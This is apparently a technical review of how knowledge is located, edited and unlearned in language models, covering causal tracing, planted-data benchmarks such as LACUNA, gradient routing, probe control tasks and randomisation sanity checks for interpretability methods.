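With some editors, the choice of layer hardly affects how often edits succeed. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate trained network to compute the weight changes for a Gemma 3 model. Editing the last three layers succeeded 94.77% of the time, compared with 95.22% for traced layers and 96.00% for layers selected separately for each input. On one measure of how well edits generalize, the traced layers scored 75.01 and the last three scored 70.90, but on another measure the difference was only 0.24 points.

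### Editing where the model looks up the fact

An edited model can give the new answer to the prompt used for editing but still reveal the old one when asked differently. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that location matters more for this kind of robustness, and that causal tracing selects the wrong parts of the network because it scores them by their effect on the final answer. This favours parts that extract a fact and put it into words. They instead look for the MLPs that first add the fact to the subject's activations, which they call the fact lookup mechanism.

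They used Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the activations. Probe accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they selected the MLPs in those layers.

CounterFact's answers do not fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so Guo and colleagues first found the attention heads and MLPs that directly affect the answer. They then looked for earlier MLPs whose outputs strongly affect the answer through these components.

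The edits were ordinary fine-tuning restricted to the selected weights. The number of trainable weights was the same for the lookup location, the locations from causal tracing and attribution patching, and a random selection. On the training prompts, all the edits of individual facts worked about equally well, much as Hase and colleagues would predict.

The researchers assigned wrong sports to 16 or 64 athletes, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Models edited at the lookup layers chose the new sport at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than models edited elsewhere. The next table gives results for a related task, making the model forget the sport of every basketball player. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

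| Trained weights | Still correct, original prompt | Still correct, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Editing the location found by causal tracing does far worse here than training the whole model. Editing the lookup layers does better than training the whole model, but by a much smaller margin (11.0% against 19.6%). Most of the difference between the two locating methods therefore comes from how badly the traced location performs.

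The 11.0% also does not show that the model has forgotten anything. Guessing among four sports would give 25%. Since the task covers every basketball player, the model may have learned only to avoid the answer "basketball".

The tests on individual athletes avoid this problem and include a better control. Training a random selection of MLPs with the same settings gave worse results on the multiple-choice questions than training the lookup layers, and the gap was larger for the CounterFact facts. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of MLPs matters, and not only the decision to leave attention alone.

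Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, then tested them on the other half. Models edited at traced locations recovered up to 63% of the old answers, while those edited at the lookup layers recovered only about 20%. Random guessing among the three sports would score about 33%, so 20% is no sign that the knowledge survived. But models edited at random places, or throughout the network, also resisted retraining fairly well, so this test is mainly evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit.

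In a final test, Guo and colleagues used probes to read the athletes' sports from the edited models' activations. After edits at traced locations, the probes still recovered the old sport almost perfectly in early layers. This fits the idea that such edits override a fact later in the network and leave the original in place. The probes recovered the old sport least often after edits at the lookup layers, but Guo and colleagues had also used probes to choose those layers, which weakens this result as support for the lookup location.

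These results do not contradict those of Hase and colleagues, because edits at many layers can make the model give the new answer, but only edits at some of those layers carry over to a different kind of question.

### Tracing the relation instead of the subject

The Space Needle trace adds noise to the subject, and the location it finds depends on that choice. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead added noise to the relation (words such as "is in the city of") and averaged the traces of 1,207 facts. The strongest effects now involved higher MLP layers and attention in the middle and upper layers.

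The traces alone don't establish Wei and colleagues' conclusion that models store entities and relations separately and that attention holds much of the knowledge about relations. Noise in the relation damages different tokens than noise in the entity does, often later ones, and restoring the answer then requires repairing the information those tokens pass on. The strongest effect could therefore move to a different location even if the fact were stored in the same weights.

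They also compared editing the relation with editing the entity. With ROME in GPT-2 XL, relation edits succeeded 99.99% of the time by the relation measure but only 27.92% by the entity measure. Entity edits succeeded 99.93% of the time by the entity measure and 96.12% by the relation measure, though the relation score fell to 74.46% on rephrased prompts. So the two edits aren't interchangeable. Meng and colleagues had already noted a similar limit, that changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it names as Seattle's landmark.

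### Forgetting with fewer layers

Work on removing whole abilities also supports editing only located layers. In *QR-Erase*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) first train one small weight update on the material to be forgotten and another on the material to be kept. They then remove from the first update the directions it shares with the second, and subtract the rest from the model's weights.

One method measures task energy, the size of the first update at each layer, and edits only the layers with above-average values. If four layers had updates of size 4, 3, 2 and 1, their shares of the total would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average share is 0.25, so the method would edit the first two layers.

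The table compares applying the same edit at all layers with applying it only at the selected ones. In the first two rows, the edit is meant to make Llama 3 70B forget arithmetic while keeping its performance on a related mathematics test. In the last two, it is meant to make Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes speech, forget which speakers were in selected recordings.

| Test | Unedited | All layers | Selected layers |
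|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (to forget) | 99.5% | 81.3% | 20.3% |
| Mathematics (to keep) | 50.5% | 47.5% | 48.1% |
| Selected recordings (to forget) | 94.4% | 52.5% | 15.7% |
| Other recordings (to keep) | 93.7% | 84.6% | 86.3% |

Lizzo and Heck take this as evidence that knowledge is concentrated in a few layers. But according to their formula, both edits change the selected layers by the same amount, and the only difference is that the restricted edit leaves the other layers unchanged. Concentrated knowledge would explain why the restricted edit causes about as much forgetting as the full edit, but not why it causes far more.

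Perhaps the changes in the other layers counteract the forgetting, or the two versions differ in some way that the formula leaves out. The main experiments include no comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen layers. Task energy measures where new training changed the weights most, which may not be where earlier training stored the ability.

### What else the location holds

A tracing score measures how a location affects one answer. The harm an edit does depends partly on what else uses the same weights, which the score doesn't measure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested the effect of entanglement, the structure shared by the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept.

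Six language models with 254 million weights each were trained on the same Wikipedia articles. In every block, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons were reserved for biology. During one phase of training, biology articles changed only the weights of those heads and neurons, and the model trained on some of the other articles with them switched off. This phase took up between 0% and 100% of the training steps, depending on the model. The longer it lasted, the further apart the activations for biology and other subjects became, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

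Wybitul and colleagues then made each model forget biology with three standard methods, none of which used information about how the model had been trained. They compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting, a 0.4 increase in loss on biology articles. With two of the methods, the least entangled models had about a quarter as much damage as the ordinarily trained one. With the third, the ordinarily trained model had about 1.3 times as much damage as the least entangled models, but the error ranges overlapped.

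The articles and forgetting methods were the same, so the different results must come from the trained models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. It pushes biology into a small set of weights, so it changes where the knowledge is as well as what shares its activations, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Still, it suggests that two layers with equal tracing scores could differ greatly in how safely one can edit them.

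## Tests on models whose knowledge was planted in known weights

Guo and colleagues used probes both to choose layers and to check their edits, and many evaluations of locating methods have a similar weakness. Even if integrated gradients and causal tracing select the same layer, both could be wrong for the same reason. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that comparing methods this way is circular because there is no independent reference.

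One remedy is to choose where the knowledge will be stored before the model learns anything. The experimenter picks some weights, lets training on certain texts change only those weights, and then checks whether a locating method finds them.

### Planting single sentences

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted 156 sentences in models whose original training data predated 2021. The sentences were about things that became well known that year, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model, chose 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons at random, and fine-tuned only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. A locating method then selected a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer, and its recall was the share of the planted neurons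 that it selected.

They compared five methods. Activations ranks neurons by the size of the signal each one adds, and integrated gradients works much as it did for Dai and colleagues. Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time. Slimming and Hard Concrete come from pruning, which removes parts that a network can do without. Both give every neuron a multiplier and train all the multipliers together, keeping the memorised text probable while pushing as many as possible towards zero.

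The table gives results for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The first two columns show recall when the knowledge was planted in 0.1% of the neurons. The last two come from a deletion test on texts the model memorised in its ordinary training, such as mailing addresses, web links and Bible verses. Chang and colleagues switched off the top 0.5% of neurons for one text, then measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost in predicting that text's tokens and those of the other memorised texts.

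| Method | Recall, selecting 0.1% | Recall, selecting 0.5% | Loss on the target text | Loss on other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5% | 86.7% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 48.3% | 73.9% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Activations | 21.6% | 52.5% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.0% | 30.2% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-Out | 16.5% | 26.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Random | about 0.1% | about 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

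All five methods do far better than chance, so they detect something about where training put the sentence. But selecting 0.5% of the neurons means selecting five times as many as the researchers planted, so even at 86.7% recall, only about 17% of the selected neurons are planted ones. Editing the whole selection would mostly change neurons unrelated to the sentence.

Recall also depends on how concentrated the planted knowledge is. When knowledge was planted in 1% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, integrated gradients found only 4.3% of those neurons when it selected 1% of neurons. Perfect recall may be the wrong goal, though, because fine-tuning may barely use some of the neurons it was allowed to change, and a method that leaves those out is arguably correct.

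Chang and colleagues attribute the pruning methods' success to training all the multipliers together, while the other methods score each neuron separately. This explanation fits an output *a*₁ × *a*₂, where neither neuron has an effect alone. It also fits the results for Zero-Out, which measures each neuron's effect directly but doesn't find the best set to delete.

The deletion test showed some overlap between the neurons found for different memorised texts, but less than Boglioni and colleagues suggest when they cite it as evidence that those neurons are largely shared. With Hard Concrete, the loss on other texts was about a fifth of the loss on the target in this model, a quarter in a larger Pythia model and a twelfth in GPT-2 XL. Much of the overlap was between related texts. For example, deleting the neurons for one mailing address also damaged other addresses. Chang and colleagues leave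 open whether the method was imprecise or the model really uses the same neurons for similar texts. Their planted sentences can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because each copy of the model contains only one planted sentence.

The memorised texts were also spread over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, switching off neurons across 47 layers erased more of a text than switching off the same total number in any single layer except layer 1, where the deletion also badly damaged other texts.

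### Planting personal data in scattered weights

LACUNA plants far more data to test unlearning methods, which make a trained model forget something. The data is 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. Boglioni and colleagues divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. The eligible weights are all those outside the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks.

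They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. Ordinary text could change every weight, but text about someone in group 3 could change only group 3's weights. Finally, they trained the last two blocks to answer questions about the profiles. The models' general abilities stayed about the same, and both could recite enough of the planted details for the test. Neither model had memorised the details reliably when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights.

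Three groups contain the data to be forgotten, so the target is 15% of the eligible weights. The data to be kept is in the other three groups. After an unlearning method has edited the model, every weight gets a score for how strongly the method changed it. Localisation precision is the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for these scores:

AUC = probability that a random target weight scores higher than a random other weight

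Suppose an edit changes two target weights by 0.9 and 0.4, and three other weights by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each target weight with each other weight gives six pairs. The target weight changes more in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. A method that edits without regard to the target gets 0.5.

Boglioni and colleagues tried scoring the change by its size, by whether it reversed what the planting had done, and by whether it was larger than in a model without planted weights. For each method, they report the score that gives the highest AUC.

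The next table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less probable. AlphaEdit, which is derived from ROME, is applied here to layers 4 to 8, a choice based on earlier work rather than on tracing these models. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to train. OracleGrad is given the target weights and trains only those, lowering the probability of the data to be forgotten and raising that of the data to be kept.

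| Method | Localisation precision | Tokens still correct, data to forget | Tokens still correct, data to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% |

The best existing method, SimNPO, therefore barely exceeds chance at 0.515, and because it has no locating step, that score is not the result of a search. The two methods that do select a location score exactly 0.500. The test's design makes this almost inevitable, because both methods select whole components of the network and the target weights are scattered evenly, making up about 15% of any large weight matrix. A method therefore gets the same share of target weights whichever matrices it selects. It could do better only by changing the target weights more than the other weights in the same matrix, but Boglioni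 and colleagues found that precision was no higher within the selected components.

In preliminary tests, they also planted the data in whole attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorised it about as well as they did with scattered weights. They chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about the architecture. Whole heads and neurons would have been a fairer test of AlphaEdit and MemFlex, since those methods could have located the data there.

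OracleGrad's precision is high by construction, so it serves only as a reference point. Ties could explain why it is 0.915 rather than 1. If the other weights don't change at all, any target weights that also stay the same are tied with them, and precision would fall to 0.915 if about 17% of the target weights did so.

OracleGrad uses a simple training objective, yet it makes the model forget more of the email addresses than SimNPO does, with less damage. In the 7-billion-weight model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

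Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten data. They repeated the question-answering training on other planted people, then asked the model 200 times about each of 100 people it should have forgotten. Many email addresses returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. They conclude that precise edits erase knowledge instead of just hiding it, as imprecise edits do.

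The results for numbers, however, show that an edit can withstand this attack without targeting the planted weights. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, although its precision was only about 0.51. The larger model leaked no phone numbers at all after editing with MemFlex. The attack is also fairly mild if it trains only the last two blocks, as in the original procedure.

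### The same edit in the right place and the wrong place

OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their training objectives as well as in which weights they train, so comparing them can't show how much the choice of weights contributed. The missing control would apply OracleGrad's training to an equally large set of wrong weights. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of control on another set of planted facts.

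The researchers used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They first trained all of each model's weights on the 90% of the data that it should keep. They then chose 10% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output weights on the remaining 10% of the data. To make the model forget that second portion of the data, they trained either the same neurons (the true region) or an equally large random set of other neurons. They did this with four unlearning objectives and five random seeds.

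An unlearning method can always forget more by doing more damage, so Lee and colleagues compared whole trade-offs instead of single results. They mixed the weights from before and after unlearning in different proportions:

mixed weights = (1 − α) · weights before + α · weights after

As α rises from 0 to 1, the model forgets more and retains less. One measure is the area under the resulting curve of retention against forgetting. The other is how well the model has forgotten when its general performance has fallen to 95% of its starting value.

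Across two models, four objectives and two measures, the true region did better in nine of 16 comparisons and the random region in seven. No difference was statistically significant (all *p* > 0.3). With negative preference optimization, the objective from which SimNPO derives, the areas in Llama were 0.619 for the true region and 0.625 for the random one. A small advantage could go undetected with only five seeds, but these results don't suggest a large one. A test on invented personal records gave a similar result, with 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for the random one (*p* = 0.44).

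Lee and colleagues used Activations, MemFlex and a third existing method, WAGLE, to select 10% of the neurons in a model trained on the whole dataset. All three gave a worse trade-off than randomly selected neurons on both measures. The researchers had adapted MemFlex and WAGLE to select neurons, which might have weakened them. But WAGLE also failed to beat random selection in its original form, which selects individual weights.

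Lee and colleagues considered whether the training objectives caused this result, since they depend only on the model's answers. In another experiment on Llama, they trained the MLP outputs at every layer to match those of the model that had never seen the data to be forgotten. Training the wrong neurons still reproduced those outputs about as well as training the right ones.

Editing the wrong neurons can hide planted knowledge on some questions without removing it, because an MLP's output is a sum over neurons and one neuron can cancel what another contributes. Suppose planting added (0, 1) to neuron A's output weights, and A's activity is 2 on some question. The planted change then adds (0, 2) to the MLP's output. If neuron B, outside the region where the knowledge was planted, has an activity of 1 on that question, subtracting (0, 2) from B's output weights cancels the addition. But if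 the question is reworded so that A's activity is still 2 and B's is 0, the planted (0, 2) remains in the output. Reversing the change to A's weights would remove the addition on both questions.

So the experiments may disagree less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues measured how well a model forgets and what it retains, and cancelling should do as well as reversing on these measures. They did not try to bring the data back by further training, which is where precision has its advantage, according to LACUNA.

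How the kept data is stored could also matter. In LACUNA, the kept profiles have their own weights, which OracleGrad never changes. In Lee and colleagues' models, training on the kept data had changed all the weights, so the true region held as much of that data as any random region did. Confining an edit to the true region could therefore protect the kept data in LACUNA but not in Lee and colleagues' models. Most real models are probably more like Lee and colleagues', because nobody has separated the data to be kept from the data to be forgotten.

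The two studies also planted the knowledge differently. LACUNA used scattered weights throughout the network and mixed the profiles with billions of tokens of ordinary text, while Lee and colleagues used the output weights of whole neurons and a short round of fine-tuning. Any of these differences could contribute, but the missing control seems the most important. Until someone trains LACUNA's models with OracleGrad's objective on 15% of the wrong weights and repeats the attack, we can't tell whether OracleGrad did well because it had the right location, because it changed few weights, or because it left the kept profiles alone.

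### Planted and natural locations

Planting knowledge in known weights lets researchers check a locating method's answer, but it may also make the knowledge unusually hard to find. Ordinary training can change a neuron's input and output weights together, so that the neuron responds to a subject and adds information about it. A locating method can look for this structure. LACUNA ignores the structure and plants knowledge in a few randomly selected weights from each neuron. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the weights alone where they had planted data, and it scored 0.485, hardly better than the 0.438 for guessing. The random selection makes the test hard to cheat, but it also removes clues that natural locations may offer. A method that fails on LACUNA might therefore still find knowledge that a model learned in the ordinary way.

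Success on planted data may not carry over to natural knowledge either. Chang and colleagues planted their sentences after all the model's other training, and trained it on each one until it knew the sentence almost perfectly. A sentence learned among billions of others may leave a fainter trace. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to models in which training could change every weight. Boglioni and colleagues accept that knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localised.

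*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) instead identifies weight vectors for hundreds of concepts that two open models had learned naturally. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, while removing them directly also removed the knowledge. The vectors were themselves found by a locating method, so judging other methods against them is partly circular. Removing them tests their importance independently, but it doesn't show that they hold everything the model knows about a concept.

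### Choosing the place during training

The technique that makes planting possible can also be used to avoid the search. If developers know in advance what they may want to remove, they can train the model to keep it in a known place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing how the network learns from selected data. If *a* is a layer's output and *m* a mask of zeros and ones, the layer passes on

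*m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*a*)

where "stop" leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The sum is still *a*, so the prediction is the same as before. But only the entries where *m* is 1 pass a gradient back, so the network learns from that example only through them. LACUNA uses the same idea with masks on individual weights.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights from scratch. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass through only the first entry of the activation in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had restricted the gradient only for "California". Adding a number to that entry steered the model towards writing about California.

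They call this effect absorption. Routing a few examples creates features in the chosen place, and the model then uses those features for related examples, so training is less likely to create them again elsewhere. If this holds generally, developers would not have to label every relevant text. It would also give gradient routing an advantage over filtering unwanted texts out of the training data, because a filter misses unlabelled ones.

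A test on children's stories supports this. Cloud and colleagues wanted a 28-million-weight model that could not handle stories mentioning forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. They added extra neurons, routed selected words from these stories to them during training, deleted the neurons, and repaired the model with a little training on other stories. When only some of the forest stories had labels, routing removed the ability better than filtering out the labelled stories and retraining. When all of them had labels, filtering was more robust, as expected. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew as more data was routed.

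The evidence from a larger model is less clear. Cloud and colleagues trained a 700-million-weight model and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons was not selective by itself, because it raised the loss by 1.687 on biology texts and by even more, 1.939, on ordinary educational text. After 32 steps of training on ordinary text and a brief attempt to restore the virology from two examples, the loss was 0.182 above its original value on biology texts and 0.032 above it on educational text. The increase on biology texts was almost as large, 0.171, even excluding the 20 routed words, so the effect was not limited to those words.

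The repair used ordinary text, so it would probably have restored the model's performance on ordinary text more than on virology, no matter which neurons were deleted. A control that deleted 80 other neurons per layer and repaired the model in the same way would show how much of the gap comes from routing, but the main experiments don't include one.

Routing also works for behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained a network in a simple grid world to reach squares marked with a diamond or a ghost, and routed what it learned about each kind to a separate module. They wanted it to go only to diamonds, but could see which kind it had reached in only some episodes. When they observed 5% of the squares, using the diamond module alone worked about as well as ordinary training with six times as much observation.

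Sparse Concept Anchoring acts on the activations instead of the gradients. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* describes the method, which adds terms to the training loss that pull labelled examples of a concept towards a chosen direction. Its developers have tested it only on a very small network, which compresses colours into four or five numbers and reconstructs them. The compressed colours lie on a sphere, and about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to anchor reds towards (1, 0, 0, 0).

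To suppress red, the researchers removed the part of each compressed colour that pointed in the red direction. The average squared error for red rose from 0 to about 0.28. In theory, if red comes out as a middle grey, each of the three colour values is off by 0.5, so the expected error is 0.5² = 0.25. Colours at right angles to red, such as lime and purple, did not change. Orange was partly affected, as expected from its similarity to red.

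Removing red permanently was harder. Setting the weights for the first dimension to zero also damaged cyan, because nothing had stopped the network from using the other end of that dimension for cyan. The researchers then added a fifth dimension and further terms that pushed all colours away from the reserved one early in training, before the anchor drew red into it. Zeroing the same weights now raised the error for red to about 0.34, close to the ⅓ expected if red comes out as a random colour, with no measurable effect on the other colours, including cyan. Removing a concept cleanly therefore requires keeping other concepts out of its place, as well as knowing where that place is. Wybitul and colleagues studied the same problem of entanglement in language models.

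Both techniques have drawbacks. Cloud and colleagues report that gradient routing is sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask, which makes it hard to balance forgetting against general performance. Anchoring needed longer training even for the colour network, and a schedule for how strongly each term should pull or push. Its developers have not yet tried it on a transformer, where a concept could bypass the anchored place through the running sum of activations or through attention to other tokens. Neither technique helps with a concept that nobody thought to isolate before training.

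## How a locating method can report structure that is not there

In an ordinary model, nobody knows where training put a concept, so we can't check a locating method against a known answer. But we can run the method on something that has no relevant structure and see whether it still finds some. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

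The 2025 paper reports a similar experiment on a version of BERT with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about sentiment. For 300 sentences from film reviews, the experimenters correlated the main directions of variation at each layer with whether the sentence was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level, as expected when one test in 20 passes by chance, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them. A simple probe on the same activations also did better than guessing, which is harder to attribute to chance. A plausible explanation is that a random network still gives different words different vectors, so the probe itself can learn which words go with praise.

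### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe's accuracy depends both on what the activations contain and on what the probe learns from its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the two apart. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 options, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in all sentences. "Dog" might be an adverb throughout. These labels follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

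selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do almost equally well on the real labels, but the large neural network probe does nearly as well on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Using smaller hidden layers helped, while dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

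Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which one looks like the right location. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

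Random labels are an imperfect control because a word's identity determines its label, so the activations may still contain the information needed to predict it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best way to solve a control task is to memorise the vocabulary. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. Selectivity is the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels, so a layer could score as more selective just because it blurs the identity of words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

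Researchers have since designed controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in an activation from the model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position but nothing more specific. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. This is better evidence than a high score alone, because the shuffled probes could also use position.

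Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard baseline, and interpret a high value as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That may be right, but training may not have put the property there, because an untrained network can also pass on information from its input in a form that a simple probe can use.

### Maps that survive random weights

To test whether a method depends on what a network has learned, one can erase the learning and run the method again. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier. They replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output, and redrew the maps after each stage.

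Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when no trained weights remained. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple untrained filter. Adebayo and colleagues explained this for a one-layer network, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and this pattern changes where the image has an edge.

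Another test replaced the labels instead of the weights. The researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images, such as most of a handwritten digit.

Integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network step by step. The maps still resembled the originals after much of the network was random if the signs of the scores were ignored, but with the signs included, the correlation dropped to about zero almost at once. The method multiplies the input by a gradient, so large inputs get large positive or negative scores whatever the gradient is.

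Neuron scores could have the same problem. Suppose two neurons have activities of 5 and 0.1, and a random network gives them slopes of −0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying activity by slope gives scores of −1.5 and 0.08, so the more active neuron has a much larger score in absolute value, even though the slopes are meaningless. Dai and colleagues kept the signs of their scores, and ranking by activity alone gave them quite different neurons, so this artefact can't fully explain their result. However, they did not repeat the search in a network with random weights.

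A failed randomisation test can be misleading too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. If an image contains one object, maps from a trained network and a random network may both highlight it. The paper's experiments therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave clearly different maps for a random network, so it passed the test.

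The test is still used on transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations between a vision transformer's maps before and after its weights are randomised, and suggests on this basis that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights, because an incorrect map could also change completely when the weights are randomised.

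*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network, and reports that for probes this comparison removes some findings and makes others much smaller. It also proposes milder comparisons that each test something different, such as randomising one block, using a partly trained model, or rotating the activations at random. For example, a random rotation preserves the information a linear probe can read but scrambles individual neurons, so it can test whether neurons are a meaningful unit.

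### Random dictionaries

Su and colleagues took their concept vectors for Gemma from the dictionary of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. Researchers often judge such a dictionary by how accurately it reconstructs the activations, whether its directions have clear descriptions, and whether those directions can be used to detect and edit concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether these tests can distinguish a learned dictionary from a partly random one.

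One test used artificial activations of 100 numbers each, built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without having learned the directions that produced them.

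The true directions in Gemma 2 2B are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. The encoder determines which directions are active for a given activation. The table's first row is for one type of autoencoder, and the other two rows are for another.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random ones | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
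|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept from one direction | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

A language model also wrote descriptions of what the directions respond to. Another model used those descriptions to predict which texts would activate each direction. It was right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% of the time for the one kept near random directions.

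The close matches come mostly from the version kept near random directions. Training could still move those directions, as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Suppose a direction starts at (1, 0) and the model's real feature is (0, 1), at right angles to it. Training can move the direction to (0.8, 0.6), which satisfies the rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with the real feature. So this version could have learned a good deal about Gemma. The versions with fixed random parts are cleaner controls, and they do clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

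Even fixed random directions, though, detect a concept as well as trained ones when the test uses only one direction. The test searches the dictionary's 73,728 directions for the one that best separates examples with the concept from those without it. With so many candidates, some will fit almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict against the method, and this seems fair.

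### Attention that does not measure influence

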